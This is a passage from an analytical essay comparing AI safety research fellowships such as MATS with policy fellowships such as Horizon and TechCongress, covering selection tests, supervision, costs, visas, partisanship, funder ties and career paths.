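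MATS can also test more of what it looks for in applicants than Horizon can. Applicants take a 20-minute reasoning test, and those who want to run experiments may get a coding test of three to five hours. Mentors then rank the people they want to work with. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 round, and MATS used language models to screen and score their applications. Horizon's staff and contractors grade its applicants.

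Even so, an unsigned analysis of application data from MATS (2026) found that in three rounds, coding test scores predicted who got in but had almost no relationship with how mentors later rated the fellows' work. Only applicants who had been selected received ratings, which can hide a real relationship. Still, the analysis recommended giving the test less weight or dropping it.

MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* looks at the applicants most similar to Horizon's. Given one applicant whom a mentor ranked and one whom no mentor did, MATS's score for policy and strategy applicants put the first higher 71% of the time, compared with about 82% for applicants to the experimental track. A writing test did so only 53% of the time, barely better than chance, though only 82 people took it. Being chosen by a mentor is also not the same as doing good work in a government office. But Horizon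 uses a work test too, and it would be worth checking whether the scores predict what supervisors say about fellows a year later.

MATS also scores applicants on "ToC alignment", which apparently means how well their theory of change (how they expect their work to reduce AI risk) fits the program's aims. According to the analysis, this screen is effective and takes few resources. A research program built around one problem can screen this way fairly openly, but a program that places people with elected officials would look as if it were recruiting for a cause, as the dispute over Open Philanthropy's 2021 criteria shows.

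### Who directs the work and who can judge it

Open Philanthropy gave its AI fellows a "broad mandate" to decide which research would be most valuable. MATS fellows have less freedom, though the amount varies by mentor. In a large group of projects run with Anthropic, dozens of researchers pitch ideas, and fellows get about a week to try some before stating their preferences. A cybersecurity group sets the research direction and lets fellows decide how to pursue it. At Horizon, the host organization fully supervises and directs the fellow's work (Ogar, 2026, *Horizon Fellowship 2027 for Emerging Tech Experts (Funded)*).

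A researcher who picks a bad question mainly wastes their own time and the funder's money. But a Senate fellow speaks for a senator, who has to answer to voters for what the office does, so the senator's staff must be able to overrule the fellow.

Research is also easier for outsiders to judge, because most of it ends in a paper. Other scientists can repeat an experiment or point out a mistake in a proof. MATS reports more than 215 publications in four years. It reported about 7,400 citations in the call for its summer 2026 round and more than 17,000 in the call for winter 2027. Anyone can look up citations, though they are a crude measure, since a widely cited paper may do nothing to make AI safer.

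A congressional fellow's best work may be a private memo that persuades a member to drop a bad amendment. If the memo works, there is nothing to publish, and the member takes credit for any bill that passes. Think tank fellows, however, publish under their own names. A funder that wants visible results may therefore favor think tanks, even if a fellow in an agency would do more good.

Research results also show sooner. MATS fellows present their projects at a symposium at the end of the program. In a 2025 survey of alumni, MATS found that 33% to 40% of respondents from the two newest groups had published something, compared with 64% to 100% in earlier groups. The groups were tiny and successful alumni were probably more likely to answer, so the true rates may be lower. A policy fellow can also be useful within months, as the COVID test program showed. But Horizon mainly wants to start careers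 in public service, and it takes years to judge whether it has succeeded.

### What stops each kind of program from growing

Research programs are short of mentors. The people best able to train AI safety researchers are usually busy with their own research, and each can supervise only a few newcomers at once. According to *MATS mentor selection*, MATS added fewer mentors and trainees in its winter 2024-25 round than it had hoped, and took 77 trainees. It has since found more mentors and now runs three rounds a year.

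Computing is the other large expense. MATS' computing budget rose from $12,000 per fellow in summer 2026 to $24,000 for winter 2027, more than that cohort's $19,200 stipend. Policy fellows mostly need a laptop, plus a desk that their host supplies.

A shortage of host offices doesn't seem to limit Horizon in the same way. Most fellows get more than one offer, and Horizon's main limit is the staff time needed for individual help.

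The shortage comes later, when fellows look for permanent jobs. Technical researchers can create some of their own. About 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded AI safety startups, and alumni have founded more than 30 initiatives overall. Policy fellows can't create government jobs this way, so a program that doubled its classes without more government vacancies would probably send more of its alumni to think tanks or out of policy.

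### Passports, parties and donors

The AI Fellowship accepted doctoral students in any country. MATS also takes people of any nationality and arranges US J-1 visas for educational exchanges. Someone who can't get one may be able to work from the London office, though MATS doesn't help with British visas. Accepting people from any country makes sense for research, because a good paper is equally useful whoever wrote it. Government jobs depend on citizenship and clearances, and Horizon's rules largely follow from those requirements.

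Washington programs can have strict work authorization rules even when they don't place people in government. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, offers a three-month fellowship at its Washington office with a $21,000 stipend. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* requires the right to work in the United States and does not offer visa sponsorship.

A policy program also needs the trust of both parties, a concern that technical researchers can mostly ignore. A student can study how language models store information whether or not Republicans and Democrats like the project. But if one party stops trusting a policy program, the program loses half its possible hosts in Congress, and that party may be in control after an election.

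Technical and policy programs also differ in the ties they can have to AI companies. MATS advertises mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind because applicants want to work with them and perhaps get hired. For a congressional fellowship, the same ties would be a conflict of interest. TechCongress refuses corporate money, caps each funder's share of its budget at 20%, and gives funders no say in choosing fellows or offices.

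A donor can bias research too, mainly by deciding which questions get money. If a funder worried about catastrophe pays for most AI safety research, there will be more papers about catastrophe. But readers can check the methods in each paper, while voters have no way to check what a fellow told a senator in private, so they have more reason to ask who paid for the advice. Open Philanthropy kept its name on the AI Fellowship from 2018 to 2022. The policy program dropped the name after its first class, but Horizon's opponents still bring up its connection to Open Philanthropy.

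### Whether to retrain the engineer or the policy expert

Zwetsloot described CSET as preferring to hire policy people and teach them AI, while the 2021 organizers thought newcomers could easily learn how government works. Both views can make sense, though they seem to conflict, because someone can learn a field's basic concepts quickly and still lack the skill to work in it. After an afternoon spent learning what a markup or a training run is, an engineer may still write memos that no one finishes reading, and a lawyer may still be unable to tell whether a company's safety test was any good.

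Zwetsloot's observation was also about risk to the employer. A policy analyst who never gets very good at AI can still write a clear report on export controls, while a programmer who turns out to hate policy work may produce nothing a think tank can use. This difference in risk explains why CSET hired as it did, but it doesn't show which people did better after two or three years.

The evidence for retraining technical people is better, mainly because programs have counted how many move into policy. About a quarter of TechCongress' fellows have become full-time congressional staffers, and the program's post *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) introduces the five who did so that year. One of them, Connor Sandagata, now advises Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, on subjects including AI, export controls and data center permits. TechCongress also says that over two-thirds of its fellows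 stay in the public sector. Technical people can therefore make the move, though TechCongress chose these fellows partly because they seemed likely to do so.

Several programs now teach technology to people who already work in policy, though they have published less about their results. The Congressional Technology & Policy Fellowship at Georgetown University's McCourt School of Public Policy teaches congressional staff on Friday afternoons, from October 24 to December 12 in 2025. Staff keep their jobs, so the program doesn't have to pay their salaries or find them a host. GovAI may let government staff do its fellowship part-time. According to the La Follette School, Horizon's Career Accelerator is also for experienced policy professionals who have recently become interested in AI.

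MATS also wants such people, particularly those with a background in national security, cybersecurity, biosecurity or US-China relations. But knowing how government works is probably not enough to get in. In the summer 2026 round, 91 policy and governance applicants had low scores for research skills, and mentors ranked none of them. Mentors may never have seen some of those applications, and the score measures research ability rather than knowledge of AI. Still, a former congressional aide who wants to do research would have to learn research skills as well as the technical vocabulary.

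No one appears to have directly compared teaching AI to policy people with teaching policy to technical people. For a personal office in Congress, where one aide covers AI along with several other subjects, teaching a good policy person the basics is probably faster and cheaper. For jobs such as checking a company's evidence that its model is safe, it makes more sense to start with someone who has built or tested models, because that skill takes years to learn. Horizon could help answer the question because its classes include both technical and non-technical people. It could ask supervisors to rate the same few skills after three months and again after a year, then see whether the technical fellows catch up in memo writing before the others catch up in knowledge of AI.

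### Translators

In 2021 Open Philanthropy hoped the fellowship would produce more "translators", people who can move between groups that don't understand each other well, such as researchers and policymakers. A translator can explain to an engineer why an agency can't simply adopt a better rule, and to the agency which parts of the engineer's warning are well established. Zwetsloot later described Horizon's role as mainly cultural. He told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that AI engineers in Silicon Valley and hiring managers in government come from very different worlds, and that someone had compared Horizon to a dating app.

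Open Philanthropy thought people could become good translators by changing employers and cultures every few years. This fits badly with judging the program by retention. A fellow who spends two years at the Commerce Department, three at an AI company and then returns to government may be an excellent translator, but would count as a failure if retention were measured during the years at the company.

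Moving between technical and policy work also has a drawback. Knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly, so someone who left a laboratory three years ago may be explaining systems that no longer matter. Contacts in Congress also fade as staff leave and majorities change. Someone who translates between the two fields but never returns to either can end up with an outdated understanding of both.

### Where the two kinds of program meet

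Research training and policy training already overlap. In the summer 2026 round, 584 of about 2,200 applicants to MATS chose at least one of its two policy and governance tracks, and mentors ranked 39 of them. RAND and GovAI supply some of the mentors. MATS added a biosecurity track in autumn 2026, so it now covers both of the Technology Policy Fellowship's original subjects.

Government bodies that test AI models need people with both kinds of training. The UK AI Security Institute, whose researchers mentor MATS fellows, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is in the Commerce Department, which Horizon lists as an example host. A tester has to design an experiment that a company's own scientists will take seriously, then explain to an official with no technical background what the result means and how certain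 it is.

These jobs also combine the difficulties of both fields. The tester needs research skills that AI companies pay heavily for, but earns a government salary and may need a clearance. Some results have to stay secret, so the tester can't always build a reputation by publishing. A program like MATS can teach the research skills but doesn't place people in US agencies. Horizon can help with placement, but ten weeks of evening classes won't teach a policy analyst to test a new model. A funder that wanted more testers could pay for a few months of mentored research followed by a year in the agency.
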